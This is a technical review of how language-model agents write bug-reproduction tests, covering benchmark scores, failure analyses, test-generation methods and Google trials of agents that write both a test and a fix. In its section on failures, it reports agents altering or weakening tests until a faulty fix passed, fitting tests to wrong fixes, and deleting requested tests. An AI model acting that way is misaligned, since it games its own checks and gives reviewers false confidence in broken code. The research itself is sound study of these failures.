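Scores have risen several-fold since then, but no single list compares the newest models under the same conditions. The public SWT-bench leaderboard mostly lists systems that use older models. Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen, which uses Devstral 2, has the highest score on the leaderboard's Lite list, 89.1%. It appears to belong to a separate group for systems that write stand-alone scripts without trying to fit them into the project's test framework. The best system outside this group is e-Otter++, IBM's successor to Auto-TDD, which scores 52.5% using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

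The two figures measure different tasks. A stand-alone script only has to run and fail because of the bug. An integrated test also has to be where the project's test runner will find it and work with the project's settings and conventions, which vary widely between projects. Developers can keep an integrated test as a regression test, but they would have to rewrite a script first.

Companies and researchers have published their own results for more recent models. The Chinese company MiniMax ran seven models on SWT-bench in Claude Code and averaged four runs for each, but did not say which subset of the benchmark it used. Filippelli and colleagues report scores on SWT-bench Verified for OpenHands and AssertFlip, which they describe as the two best open-source tools on that subset. Kusama and colleagues tested the newest models, but on their own benchmark.

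| Model | Scaffold | Issues | Success rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | Multi-SWT-Bench, Python | 82.5% | Kusama and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Code | SWT-bench | 80.7% | MiniMax |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | SWT-bench | 80.2% | MiniMax |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Code | SWT-bench | 79.7% | MiniMax |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | Multi-SWT-Bench, Python | 67.5% | Kusama and colleagues |
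| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | SWT-bench Verified | 62.4% | Filippelli and colleagues |

The Python figures from Kusama and colleagues come from only about 40 issues, so one issue changes them by 2.5 points. Across all eight languages, Claude Opus 5 reached 65.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 56.5% in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold.

GPT-5.2 is near the top of this table, yet Chen and colleagues found that it wrote a test file on only 2.4% of tasks when its job was to fix the bug. The model can evidently write reproduction tests but seldom saves one unless the prompt asks for it. MiniMax's own models are another sign that bug fixing and test writing can develop separately. Between versions M2 and M2.1, their score rose from 69.4% to 74.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 32.8% to 69.3% on SWT-bench.

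The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Kusama and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 11.8% of the issues in a multilingual version of SWE-agent and 55.3% in a multilingual version of OpenHands. Rankings of models vary too. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 came first on SWT-bench in an index that runs every model in the same OpenHands scaffold (OpenHands, 2026). Three months later, *The OpenHands Index*, by Michelini and Neubig, still showed Claude models far ahead of the rest in testing. In MiniMax's runs, however, the top three models came from three different companies and scored within a point of each other.

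### What a high score means

The agent in SWT-bench usually has no fix of its own when it writes the test, so it can't copy expected values from new code as an agent that has already written its fix could. A high score shows that a model can turn an issue into a test, but not that it will be as careful when it is also trying to get its own patch to pass.

Seeing a fix made little difference to the older models. When Ahmed and colleagues showed GPT-4o the reference fix, Auto-TDD reproduced 109 of the 449 issues instead of 106. In a similar trial by Mündler and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 8.1% of issues without a fix and 10.5% with the reference fix and the files it changes. It also reproduced 10.5% with an incorrect fix. Telling the model which test file to edit helped more, raising the rate to 15.1%.

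SWT-bench also judges each test against a single fix, so it can reject a sound test or accept a weak one. Filippelli and colleagues classified one failed test for xarray, a Python library for labelled data, whose logic was sound but which expected two names in the opposite order from the reference fix's output. A test can also pass on both the reference fix and a wrong fix, like the earlier test that checked only the ASCII validator. Finding such gaps requires running the test on incorrect fixes as well.

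Finally, the issues, fixes and developers' tests have been public for years, so a model may have seen all three in training. Mündler and colleagues checked whether this affected GPT-4's results. The model wrote fail-to-pass tests for 8.4% of sampled issues from before its training data ended and 4.8% of those from afterwards, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), a study of which information helps repair agents most, treats GPT-4o's results on SWE-bench Verified as more reliable than those of newer models because GPT-4o has had less exposure to the problems.

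Kusama and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access so that they couldn't look up the fix, but the models may still have memorised it in training. All 12 combinations of model and scaffold that they tried had a higher success rate on Python than on the eight languages together. Their Python issues probably come from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, because their source has exactly 500 more tasks than the 1,632 that Ahmed and Shinnar count for the other seven languages. Memorisation could explain part of the gap, but so could the larger amount of Python in training data and the design of many of these tools with Python in mind. Ahmed and Shinnar consider the Python benchmarks saturated and overfitted. Their adapted version of e-Otter++, using GPT-5.2, reproduced 46.4% of 250 Java issues.

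## Why generated tests miss the bug, and methods that make them fail for the right reason

SWT-bench scores show how many tests miss the bug, but not why. To find out, Filippelli and colleagues labelled 435 failing tests by hand. The tests came from OpenHands and from AssertFlip, a tool built only to write reproduction tests. Both tools attempted the issues in SWT-bench Verified with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Two researchers labelled the failures independently, and a third settled disagreements.

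### What was wrong with the 435 tests

The largest class, with 59% of the failures, is mechanical. The test crashed, could not start or failed on some technical detail. In one Django issue, a command for loading data crashed on tables whose names are also SQL keywords. The model's test never created the table it needed, so it crashed because the table was missing, not because of its name. About half of all 435 failures came from misused libraries, as in this case, or from errors in the test environment, as in the Astropy test with the unrecognised command-line argument.

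Another 36% of the failing tests set up or checked the wrong thing. Some had a wrong input or a faulty mock, an object that stands in for a real one during a test. In an issue about how the testing tool pytest handles binary data, the mock did not behave like Python's real input and output objects. Others had a wrong assertion. For example, a function in Astropy crashed with an `IndexError`, and the model assumed the repaired function would return an empty list. Its test accepted only that, although the function could also return a list of valid file formats. The rest of these tests ran steps that had little to do with what triggers the bug.

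In the last 4%, the model misread what the issue required. One Django issue called for a test that used the migrations library, which manages changes to a database's structure, but the model's test didn't use it.

The mix depends heavily on the tool and the model. The percentages below are shares of all the tests that each combination wrote.

| Tool and model | Tests written | All failures | Mechanical | Wrong input, assertion or steps | Misread requirement |
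| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssertFlip, GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 39.4% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 0% |
| AssertFlip, GPT-5-mini | 263 | 17.1% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini | 196 | 91.8% | 64.8% | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 464 | 39.2% | 21.8% | 15.1% | 2.4% |

OpenHands produced 362 of the 435 failures, so the overall shares mostly describe OpenHands. AssertFlip failed less often per test but wrote fewer tests. With GPT-5-mini, it produced 218 working tests, compared with 282 for OpenHands.

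GPT-5-mini made far fewer mechanical errors than GPT-4o-mini but misread requirements slightly more often. A mechanical error can hide a misread requirement. On the migrations issue, GPT-4o-mini's test in OpenHands crashed on a missing module, while GPT-5-mini's test ran past that point but ignored the requirement. Neither is a frontier model, and GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025, so mechanical errors may well be rarer with today's best models.

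Filippelli and colleagues also added a sentence of guidance to each of 11 issues on which AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini had failed. For the Astropy crash, they told the model to make its assertions reflect every file format that the function should return. Seven of the 11 new tests worked. They succeeded on all three issues where the original test had a wrong assertion and both where it had a wrong input or mock, but on only two of the six where it had misused a library.

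The result is probably optimistic. The researchers wrote each sentence after diagnosing the failure, so some gave away part of the answer, and nobody could write them that way for an open issue. The researchers also don't describe a comparison run with the original issue text, and a second attempt can succeed by chance.

### Why the right failure is harder to get than any failure

A test that consists of `assert False` fails on the buggy code, but also on every other version. *AssertFlip* (Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) lists many less obvious ways for a generated test to fail by accident, such as missing setup, unassigned variables and calls to functions the model made up.

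Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, measured how far apart the two kinds of failure are. Their test generator e-Otter, using GPT-4o, wrote one test for each of the 449 issues in TDD-Bench Verified:

| Result on the buggy code | Tests | Fail-to-pass for the reference fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 43 | 0 |
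| Failed on an assertion | 224 | 113 (50.4%) |
| Ran but failed in another way | 94 | 46 (48.9%) |
| Did not run properly | 88 | 8 (9.1%) |

Of the tests, 406 (90%) failed on the buggy code, but only 167 (37%) also passed on the reference fix. The type of failure helps predict which tests will pass on the fix. Tests that didn't run properly on the buggy code rarely did, and only about half of those that failed on an assertion did.

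A test can even fail because of the bug and still be wrong. Take this one for the username validator:

```python
def test_trailing_newline():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        isValid("name\n")
```

A generated test can fail because of the reported bug and still expect the wrong behavior. One test requires `isValid` to raise a `ValueError` for an invalid name. The buggy code returns `True`, so the test fails because of the bug. The reference fix returns `False` instead of raising an exception, so the test still fails.

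Only a run on the reference fix would settle this, and the following methods each use some other check in its place.

### Issue2Test: comparing the failure with the issue

*Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether a test's failure matches the issue. Given the issue text and the buggy repository, the model suggests several possible causes, chosen so that confirming one would rule out another, and writes a test for each. It also selects relevant files and writes guidelines for testing in that project. Because these guidelines come largely from what the model learned about the project in training, Nashid and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on private or little-known code.

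Issue2Test then runs each test on the buggy code. The model classifies any failure as a compilation error, a crash or a failed assertion, and decides whether the issue explains it. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the test passes, the model rewrites it so that the bug makes it fail.
- If an assertion fails for an unrelated reason, the model corrects the assertion.
- If the test crashes or doesn't compile for an unrelated reason, Issue2Test searches the repository for missing imports and has the model repair the test.
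- If the failure matches the issue, the loop stops and keeps the test.

The loop can run for up to 20 rounds. In one Django issue, the first test did not run because a class in it had no label assigning it to a registered part of the application. The model added the label, and the next version failed on an assertion that the model judged to match the issue. If several tests survive, the model ranks them and submits one.

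In 2025, Issue2Test used GPT-4o-mini to reproduce 84 of the 276 issues in SWT-bench Lite (30.4%). Crashes and compilation errors were the main obstacle, and 27.9% of the test cases never got past the step meant to repair them.

The check went wrong on an issue from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The issue was a request for a formatting option to apply to one more section of the documentation. The generated test failed on an assertion, and the model called the failure a "direct match" because the feature was missing. The feature was indeed missing, but the assertion still failed after the developers added it. The `ValueError` test above would get past the same check.

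Ahmed and colleagues measured how reliable such judgements are by showing GPT-4o tests with the output of their runs and asking whether each test failed for the reason in the issue. GPT-4o approved 176 of the tests written by Otter, e-Otter's forerunner, and 49 of these (28%) were not fail-to-pass for the reference fix. Some of the 49 may have failed for the right reason but checked for the wrong result, so they may not all be errors of judgement. GPT-4o also rejected 128 of the 449 tests written by developers, though all 449 are fail-to-pass.

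The judge is useful despite these errors. When Ahmed and colleagues removed it from e-Otter and allowed only one repair, the share of issues reproduced fell from 37.2% to 29.4%.

### AssertFlip: first a test that passes, then its opposite

AssertFlip avoids many accidental failures by not asking for a failing test at first. For the username bug, it would ask the model for `assert isValid("name\n") == True`. This is the test with the buggy oracle from the first section, but here the model writes it on purpose and then corrects it:

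1. Agentless, the repair pipeline described earlier, finds the code that probably contains the bug. From this code and the issue, the model plans a test.
2. The model writes a test that passes on the buggy code and asserts the wrong behaviour. If the test fails, the model revises it with the help of the error message, up to ten times.
3. The model inverts the assertion so that it requires the correct behaviour, and changes as little else as possible.
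4. AssertFlip runs the new test on the buggy code, and a model judges whether the failure matches the issue. If it doesn't, the process starts again with a different plan.

Khatib and colleagues illustrate this with an Astropy bug that converted certain arrays to another type when a user added them to a table. The first test asserted that the conversion took place, and the inverted test asserted that it didn't.

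A test that has passed once has working imports and setup, so a failure after the inversion probably comes from the assertion. This fits the counts by Filippelli and colleagues, who found that with GPT-5-mini, 1.9% of AssertFlip's tests hit an environment error, compared with 7.3% for OpenHands.

In 2025, Khatib and colleagues reported a success rate of 43.6% on SWT-bench Verified. Ahmed and colleagues list AssertFlip at 36.0% on SWT-bench Lite with GPT-4o.

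Inverting an assertion is easy when only two answers are possible, because if `True` is wrong, `False` must be right. But if the old code crashes, the crash doesn't show what a working function would return, so the model has to work that out from the issue. AssertFlip generated the Astropy test that accepted only an empty list. The tool had ruled out broken code in the test, but not a wrong guess about the correct result.

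The first test can also pass for the wrong reason, because AssertFlip lets it expect an exception and an unrelated one may satisfy it. The Django test without a table, also from AssertFlip, may have passed this way, because the bug and the missing table both make the database command fail.

### Otter and e-Otter++: choosing among several tests

Another approach is to write several tests and pick the most promising one. *Otter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) starts from the issue and the old code. The model first looks for relevant test files and the functions that probably need fixing, then plans what to read and which test to write or modify. Otter checks that the files and functions in the plan exist, and the model can revise the plan up to five times before writing the test. Otter then searches the repository to repair missing or invented imports.

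Otter++ adds four tests, which the model writes without planning and from different parts of the context. If the search has found the wrong file, a prompt that omits that file may work better. Otter++ runs all five tests on the buggy code and discards those that pass. It prefers tests that fail on an assertion, then tests that run but fail in another way, then tests that don't run properly. It breaks ties using a fixed order of the prompts.

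With GPT-4o, Otter reproduced 31.4% of the issues in TDD-Bench Verified, and Otter++, which generates five tests per issue and selects one, reproduced 37.0%. On 44% of the issues, at least one of the five tests was fail-to-pass, meaning it failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. The selection therefore missed a good test on about 7% of issues. It relies only on how each test failed on the old code, and about half of e-Otter's tests that failed on an assertion were not fail-to-pass.

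The successor, e-Otter++, runs the tests on substitutes for the missing fix. It chooses from ten tests, five of them based on rewritten versions of the issue. One rewrite removes code snippets because they can mislead the model. For example, a SymPy issue used the library NumPy, which was not installed in that project's environment, and the model copied NumPy into its test. Other rewrites simplify the text, put it into a standard format, or add a first attempt at a test or a fix.

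Each test then goes through a repair loop like the one in Issue2Test. When the judge rejects a failure, it also identifies the line that probably caused the failure, the most relevant part of the issue and any functions that the model should read before trying again. The loop allows ten attempts, but fewer than 2% of the tests that used all ten were fail-to-pass.

To select a test, e-Otter++ uses five candidate fixes that Agentless has already generated. It keeps the tests that fail on the buggy code and pass on a candidate fix, then ranks them by type of failure as Otter++ does. If several remain, it picks the one that covers the most changed lines, averaged over the five fixes. If no test passes on any of the fixes, it chooses among all ten tests by coverage.

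This helps even if some of the candidate fixes are wrong, because a test with a broken import, for example, fails on all of them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, selecting tests by coverage alone reproduced 213 of the 449 issues in TDD-Bench Verified (47.4%). Adding the candidate fixes raised this to 283 (63.0%).

But a bad test can survive if a candidate fix happens to share its mistake. If one fix made `isValid` raise a `ValueError`, the faulty test for the username bug would fail on the old code and pass on that fix. Ahmed and colleagues don't name a real case of this, but they do report how often e-Otter++ had a good test and chose a bad one. At least one of the ten tests was fail-to-pass on 322 issues, and e-Otter++ chose wrongly on 39 of them. A repair agent that later uses the chosen test to check one of the same candidate fixes would also be relying on circular evidence. Ahmed and colleagues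 therefore suggest using separate systems to generate the candidate fixes and the final fix.

e-Otter++ reproduced 42.7% of 267 issues that people filed in 2025, after the training data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended. Memorisation could explain part of the drop from 63.0%, but these issues came from 152 mostly less popular projects, whose issues may be harder to understand.

### ReProAgent: diagnosing the bug before writing the test

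*ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) gives the model more freedom to investigate. The agent receives only the issue and the repository, but at each stage it can search files, follow function calls through a map of the code and run commands.

One of their examples is a Django issue about messages that a website shows to its users. A message could carry an empty string as a tag, but after Django had stored and reloaded the message, the tag had become `None`. The agent went through four stages:

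1. It searched for the faulty code, narrowing it down from files to functions and lines.
2. It traced how the bug arises. The code for storing messages tested `if obj.extra_tags`, and Python treats an empty string as false, so it dropped the tag.
3. It planned the setup, the input and the assertion.
4. It wrote a test that stores and reloads a message with an empty tag and asserts that the tag is still an empty string.

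Zhang and colleagues report that Issue2Test failed to reproduce this issue.

In the fourth stage, the agent runs the test on the buggy code and revises the test if it passes. If the test fails, the model checks that it matches the issue, that the failure follows from the test's logic and not from something like a missing package, and that the observed error matches the one in the issue. The agent can revise the test up to 20 times, but the tests that worked needed only 1.29 rounds of feedback on average.

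With GPT-5-mini, ReProAgent reproduced 58.4% of the issues in SWT-bench Lite and 70.3% in SWT-bench Verified. OpenHands with the same model reproduced 38.0% and 62.4%. ReProAgent's Lite figure may be slightly too high because it covers 267 issues instead of the usual 276. Counting the nine missing issues as failures would lower it to 56.5%.

To see which stages mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the model Qwen3-Coder on SWT-bench Lite:

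| Version | Issues reproduced |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 56.9% |
| Without tracing the cause | 53.3% |
| Without planning the test | 52.2% |
| Without searching for the faulty code | 47.8% |
| Without feedback and review | 18.8% |

The diagnosis helps, but running and revising the test matters far more. Zhang and colleagues removed the feedback and the three comparisons together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The agent can also write a good test without finding the bug. With GPT-5-mini, it reproduced 67.8% of the Lite issues where it had found the right place in the code and 50.7% of those where it hadn't. A reproduction test calls the program from outside, so it can trigger a bug even when the agent doesn't know exactly where the bug is.

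Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tests passed the review and then failed on the reference fix. The `ValueError` test would satisfy all three comparisons. It uses a name with a trailing newline, as in the issue. It fails because no exception occurs, as expected from its logic, and no exception occurs because the validator accepts the name. Reading the failure more carefully cannot catch the mistake, because the test is wrong about what the fixed code should do.

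### Success rates on SWT-bench Lite

All of these methods have results on SWT-bench Lite, which allows a rough comparison. The years are those of publication.

| Method | Model | Year | Issues reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Otter | GPT-4o | 2025 | 25.4% |
| Otter++ | GPT-4o | 2025 | 29.0% |
| Issue2Test | GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 30.4% |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | 2025 | 36.0% |
| e-Otter++ | GPT-4o | 2025 | 40.2% |
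| e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 52.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | 2026 | 38.0% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | 2026 | 58.4% |

The fairest comparisons are between rows with the same model. With GPT-4o, using candidate fixes to choose tests (e-Otter++) did better than inverting a passing test (AssertFlip), and both did better than choosing tests by type of failure. But e-Otter++ led AssertFlip by only about 12 issues, and Zhang and colleagues list AssertFlip at 38.0%, which would halve that lead. Switching e-Otter++ from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 12.3 percentage points, more than the difference between the two methods.

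The methods also differ in price. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that e-Otter++ costs $2.75 per issue with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including the candidate fixes, whereas ReProAgent averages $0.14 with GPT-5-mini. The median for Issue2Test is about $0.05. The approach of e-Otter++ would be cheaper for an agent that is already repairing the bug, because the agent would produce candidate fixes anyway.

ReProAgent's lead over OpenHands shrinks from 20.4 points on Lite to 7.9 on Verified. Verified contains only issues that reviewers found clear, so a general agent may need less help there. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands themselves on Lite but took its score on Verified from the public leaderboard. The lead may shrink further with stronger models, and none of the trials in the table used a 2026 frontier model.

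## Writing the test and the fix in the same run

The tools in the previous section write a test and leave the fix to another program. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes the same split, with a separate agent that wrote plausible tests for 28% of 80 bugs. A plausible test fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix. But two programs take more work to maintain than one, and both have to find the cause of the bug. Cheng and colleagues therefore had a single agent write the test and the fix in the same run, and measured whether either the test or the fix got worse.

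### Why reviewers wanted a test

Google's repair agent, Passerine, works on the company's own code, and an engineer has to approve each patch before it is merged. A test gives these engineers more confidence in the fix and helps them accept the patch under Google's coding standards.

Human developers' patches often lack tests, at least for some kinds of bug. Cheng and colleagues had a language model label the patches that people at Google wrote in 2024 for null pointer exceptions, crashes that happen when a program tries to use a missing value. Only 39% of those patches added or changed a test.

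### Five instructions for the same 120 bugs

The trial used 120 bugs that people reported between May and September 2025. Of these, 36 were in C++, 34 in Java, 17 each in Go and Python, 14 in Kotlin and 2 in Dart. For each bug, a developer had written a patch of fewer than 150 lines, including a test that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The researchers did not filter the bugs by difficulty, although the length limit ruled out the largest changes.

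The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. It could search the code, view and edit files, run tests and declare itself finished, for at most 25 steps per run. Cheng and colleagues gave it five different instructions and ran each one 20 times per bug, which makes 12,000 runs:

- Fix only: write a fix.
- Test only: write a reproduction test.
- Free order: write both, in any order.
- Test first: write the test, run it to confirm that it reproduces the bug, then write the fix and run the test again.
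- Test last: write the fix, then write the test and run it to verify the fix.

When the agent had to write both the test and the fix, the researchers prompted it to put the test in the most relevant test file, unless the bug report already named a test that reproduced the bug. They then made the four runs described in the first section, using the developer's test as the hidden test.

### Writing both costs neither

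To compare the instructions, Cheng and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If c of a bug's 20 runs succeeded, the chance that a random sample of k runs contains a success is

1 − C(20 − c, k) / C(20, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score for an instruction is the average over the 120 bugs. A bug with one success in 20 runs contributes 0.05 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 20.

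Over all 20 runs, free order produced a plausible fix for 8 bugs that fix-only missed, and missed 4 that fix-only solved. For plausible tests, free order and test-only each succeeded on 8 bugs where the other failed. Many of these differences could be luck. Each of the 4 bugs that free order missed had only one plausible fix in 20 fix-only attempts, and 7 of the 8 it gained had only one in 20 free-order attempts. Writing the fix and the test together did not visibly harm either, and the small gain in fixes may not be real. Free order also did best at producing a plausible fix and a plausible test in the same patch.

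This holds for bugs with 20 attempts each, but not for a single run. When the agent could write the test and the fix in either order, it edited a test file in only 44% of its runs, compared with 68% when it was asked only for the test. Twenty attempts can make up for many missing tests, but someone who runs the agent once has a good chance of getting a fix with no test.

Tests also take extra steps, because the agent has to run them and repair the ones that break. Runs that produced both a test and a fix used about as many tokens as test-only runs, but substantially more than fix-only runs.

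*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* repeated the comparison outside Google, using OpenHands with GPT-5-mini on 433 problems from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent wrote both a test and a fix, 61.7% of its fixes passed the hidden tests, 3 points more than when it wrote only a fix. In the same runs, 72.3% of its tests were plausible, almost 12 points more than when it wrote only a test. The agent had one attempt per problem, so the 3-point gain could be chance, but again neither the fixes nor the tests got worse.

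### What a candidate test reveals about the fix

A candidate test fails on the buggy code and passes on the agent's own fix. Only about half of these tests were also plausible. In runs that the agent ended before the step limit, the share was 44 to 53%, depending on the instruction.

A reviewer mainly wants to know whether the fix is good. When the agent could write the test and the fix in either order, 18% of all patches had a plausible fix, compared with 44% of patches with a candidate test and 77% of patches with a plausible test. In practice, nobody can tell which patches belong to the last group, so Cheng and colleagues treat the 77% as a possible upper limit on what a test can contribute.

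In the free-order runs, 18% of patches had a plausible fix, so out of 1,000 patches, 180 would have one and 820 would not. A candidate test accompanied 41% of the plausible fixes (the recall), or about 74 patches. Since 44% of the patches with a candidate test had a plausible fix (the precision), about 74 / 0.44 = 168 patches would have a candidate test, and 94 of those would lack a plausible fix. The odds of a plausible fix are 180 to 820, or 0.22, for a patch picked at random, and 74 to 94, or 0.79, for a patch with a candidate test, which is about 3.6 times as high.

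The same calculation works for the other signals:

| Patches, out of 1,000 | Good fix | Bad fix | Share good | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 180 | 820 | 18% | 1 |
| With any test | 104 | 331 | 24% | 1.4 |
| With a candidate test | 74 | 94 | 44% | 3.6 |
| With a plausible test | 65 | 19 | 77% | 15 |

A candidate test is evidence that a fix is good, but a fix that comes with one is still more likely to be bad than good. The lack of a candidate test is weaker evidence that a fix is bad. Of the 180 good fixes, 106 have no candidate test, and 13% of the patches without one are good, not far below the 18% for all patches.

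Checking why the test fails made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues had a language model read the bug report, the patch and the test's output and judge whether the reported bug caused the failure. Keeping only the candidate tests the model approved raised the share of good fixes from 44% to 45%.

"Good" here means only that the fix passes the developer's test. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which Passerine produced at least one plausible patch in 20 runs for 25.6% of the human-reported bugs. When the researchers read the patches, they found one that matched the developers' fix in meaning for only 17.9% of those bugs.

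The multipliers may also be much smaller for other agents. In the 433 runs from *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, 313 tests were plausible, and 233 of those (74%) came with a plausible fix. That is close to Google's 77%, but 61.7% of all the fixes were plausible, so a plausible test multiplied the odds of a plausible fix by only about 1.8, compared with 15 at Google. One likely reason is that many of Google's runs ended without a test, or ran out of steps before the agent had finished anything, so a good test was partly a sign that the run had gone well in general.

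A good test may also help the agent find a good fix. *TDFlow* (2025), a system that repairs code until it passes the supplied tests, succeeded on 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified when it had human-written tests. But the system could see those tests and work towards passing them. The Google data can't separate this kind of help from the simpler explanation that some bugs are easy both to fix and to test.

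### Test first or test last

When the agent could choose the order, it usually wrote the fix first. Among the free-order runs that edited any file, 25% edited a test file before a source file, compared with 79% under the test-first instruction and 4% under test-last. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the agent was confident in its first explanation of the bug and used the test to confirm it.

The table shows each conditional probability for each instruction. "Finished" counts only the runs that the agent ended itself, and "all" also includes those that hit the step limit.

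| Probability of | Given | Runs | Free order | Test first | Test last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plausible fix | nothing | all | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| plausible test | candidate test | finished | 45% | 53% | 44% |
| plausible fix | candidate test | finished | 45% | 53% | 45% |
| plausible fix | candidate test | all | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| plausible fix | plausible test | finished | 86% | 89% | 87% |
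| plausible fix | plausible test | all | 77% | 70% | 82% |
| plausible test | plausible fix | finished | 39% | 33% | 54% |

When the agent wrote candidate tests before the fix, both the tests and the accompanying fixes agreed with the reference fix more often than when it wrote the tests last. But when the fix was plausible, the test was also plausible 54% of the time for test-last, against 33% for test-first. An agent that already has a correct fix can look at what the code now does and write a test to match.

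Among runs that produced a plausible test, test-first had a plausible fix 2 percentage points more often than test-last when only finished runs are counted, but 12 points less often when all runs are counted. This is probably because a test-first run can spend most of its 25 steps on a good test and reach the limit before the fix is done. Results for patches with and without tests also support this explanation. Under test-first, patches with a test had a plausible fix less often than patches without one (16% versus 19%), while under test-last they had one more often (24% versus 11%).

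These results don't isolate the effect of order. The bugs, the model and the step limit were the same throughout, so a difference in overall results should come from the instruction or from chance, but the instructions differ in more than order. Only the test-first instruction includes running the test on the buggy code before writing the fix, and test-first's advantage on candidate tests could come from that extra check. For plausible fixes, the overall difference is a single point. In some runs, the agent also ignored the order it was given.

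The conditional probabilities are also hard to compare because they come from different sets of runs. Test-last produced candidate tests for more bugs than any other instruction. If the extra tests were for harder bugs, or if the agent shaped them around a wrong fix, they would lower test-last's average even if its other tests were no worse. Cheng and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. In the trial, neither order clearly produced more good fixes, and the results can't establish that writing the test first makes a given test better.

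*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* tested the effect of order more strictly: one version of its method required the agent to write a test before changing any source file. The share of plausible tests rose from 72.7% to 82.6%, while the share of plausible fixes stayed about the same, at 61.0% compared with 61.4%. The prompt for this phase also steered the agent towards checking visible symptoms rather than internal details, so writing the test first may not account for all of the improvement in the tests.

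Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions that five models had written for small programming tasks. They put each solution into a conversation as the model's own answer and asked the model to write tests for it. These tests caught 14% of the faults. Tests that the same models wrote in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, caught 25%. The trial left out correct solutions, so it measures only the harm of seeing the code first. Its result is therefore compatible with the Google result, where a fix that was already right seemed to help with the test. The fresh conversation also hid the code completely, whereas an agent told to write its test first can still see the code once it starts revising the test.

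Telling an agent to write tests first may also make its patches break more existing tests. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tried this instruction with a small open model on 100 tasks. The model solved 31% with or without the instruction, but the share of existing tests that its patches broke rose from 6.1% to 9.9% with it. This is weak evidence against the practice, because three Django issues account for 603 of the 799 broken tests. Without the instruction, the agent submitted no patch for two of those three issues, so it could not have broken any tests on them.

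### Deleted tests, debugging loops and shared mistakes

To find out what went wrong, Cheng and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent had edited the right files but at least one of the four test results was bad. They grouped these runs by their combination of results and read 63 free-order runs from the five most common combinations.

The most common failure was a patch with no test. Usually the agent had written one and then deleted it. In 77% of these deletions, the agent treated the test as a temporary aid for checking the fix, and in the other 23%, the test was broken and the agent could not get it to work. Some agents never wrote a test because they assumed an existing one already covered the bug.

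An agent that deletes its test may be following instructions. Prompts in other scaffolds, such as OpenHands, include an instruction to remove temporary files once the fix works. But Passerine's prompt called for a test in the relevant test file, and the agent still deleted it. Cheng and colleagues expect clearer instructions to solve much of this problem, though they did not try any.

Many other runs hit the step limit while stuck in a debugging loop. The agent kept debugging a broken test, called tools incorrectly or got lost reading similar code elsewhere. Having to revise both a test and a fix led to more mistakes. Some agents changed the test until it passed on a fix that didn't work. Others abandoned a correct fix because an unrelated or flaky test failed. After many edits, the agent had trouble telling which change had caused which error.

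In a third group of failures, the agent had fitted the fix and the test to each other. Sometimes it revised the fix until it passed an incomplete test, and the fix then failed the developer's test on a case the agent had not considered. Sometimes it wrote the test around a wrong fix, saw it pass and stopped looking for problems. In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that when an agent can edit both the fix and the test, a pass may mean that the agent improved the test or weakened it. To tell which, one has to look at what changed in the test and why.

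In the runs from *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, the fix failed on 166 of the 433 problems, the test failed on 120, and both failed on 86 (19.9%). If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, both would fail on only about 46 problems (10.6%). This pattern would appear if the agent misread some issues and made the same mistake in the fix and the test, but it would also appear if a few issues were so hard that the agent failed at both tasks without misreading anything.

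### Choosing one patch out of twenty

Passerine sends reviewers at most one patch per bug. It first discards patches that break tests, don't build, or don't meet requirements that a language model wrote for the fix. For this study, Cheng and colleagues added a check that runs the agent's test on the buggy code and rejects the patch if the test passes. Passerine already ran the test on the agent's fix, so any test that gets through both checks is a candidate test. The added check rejects a good fix if its test is useless, but can let the same fix through if it has no test.

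Running the test on the buggy code helped a different system solve more problems. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries up to eight combinations of a place in the code and a way of repairing it. The search runs the agent's test with and without each patch, and gives the patch no credit if the test passes both times. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, it solved 264 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 237 when it skipped the run without the patch. The search also uses these results to decide where to look next and when to stop, so the 27 additional problems are not purely a gain from selecting better patches.

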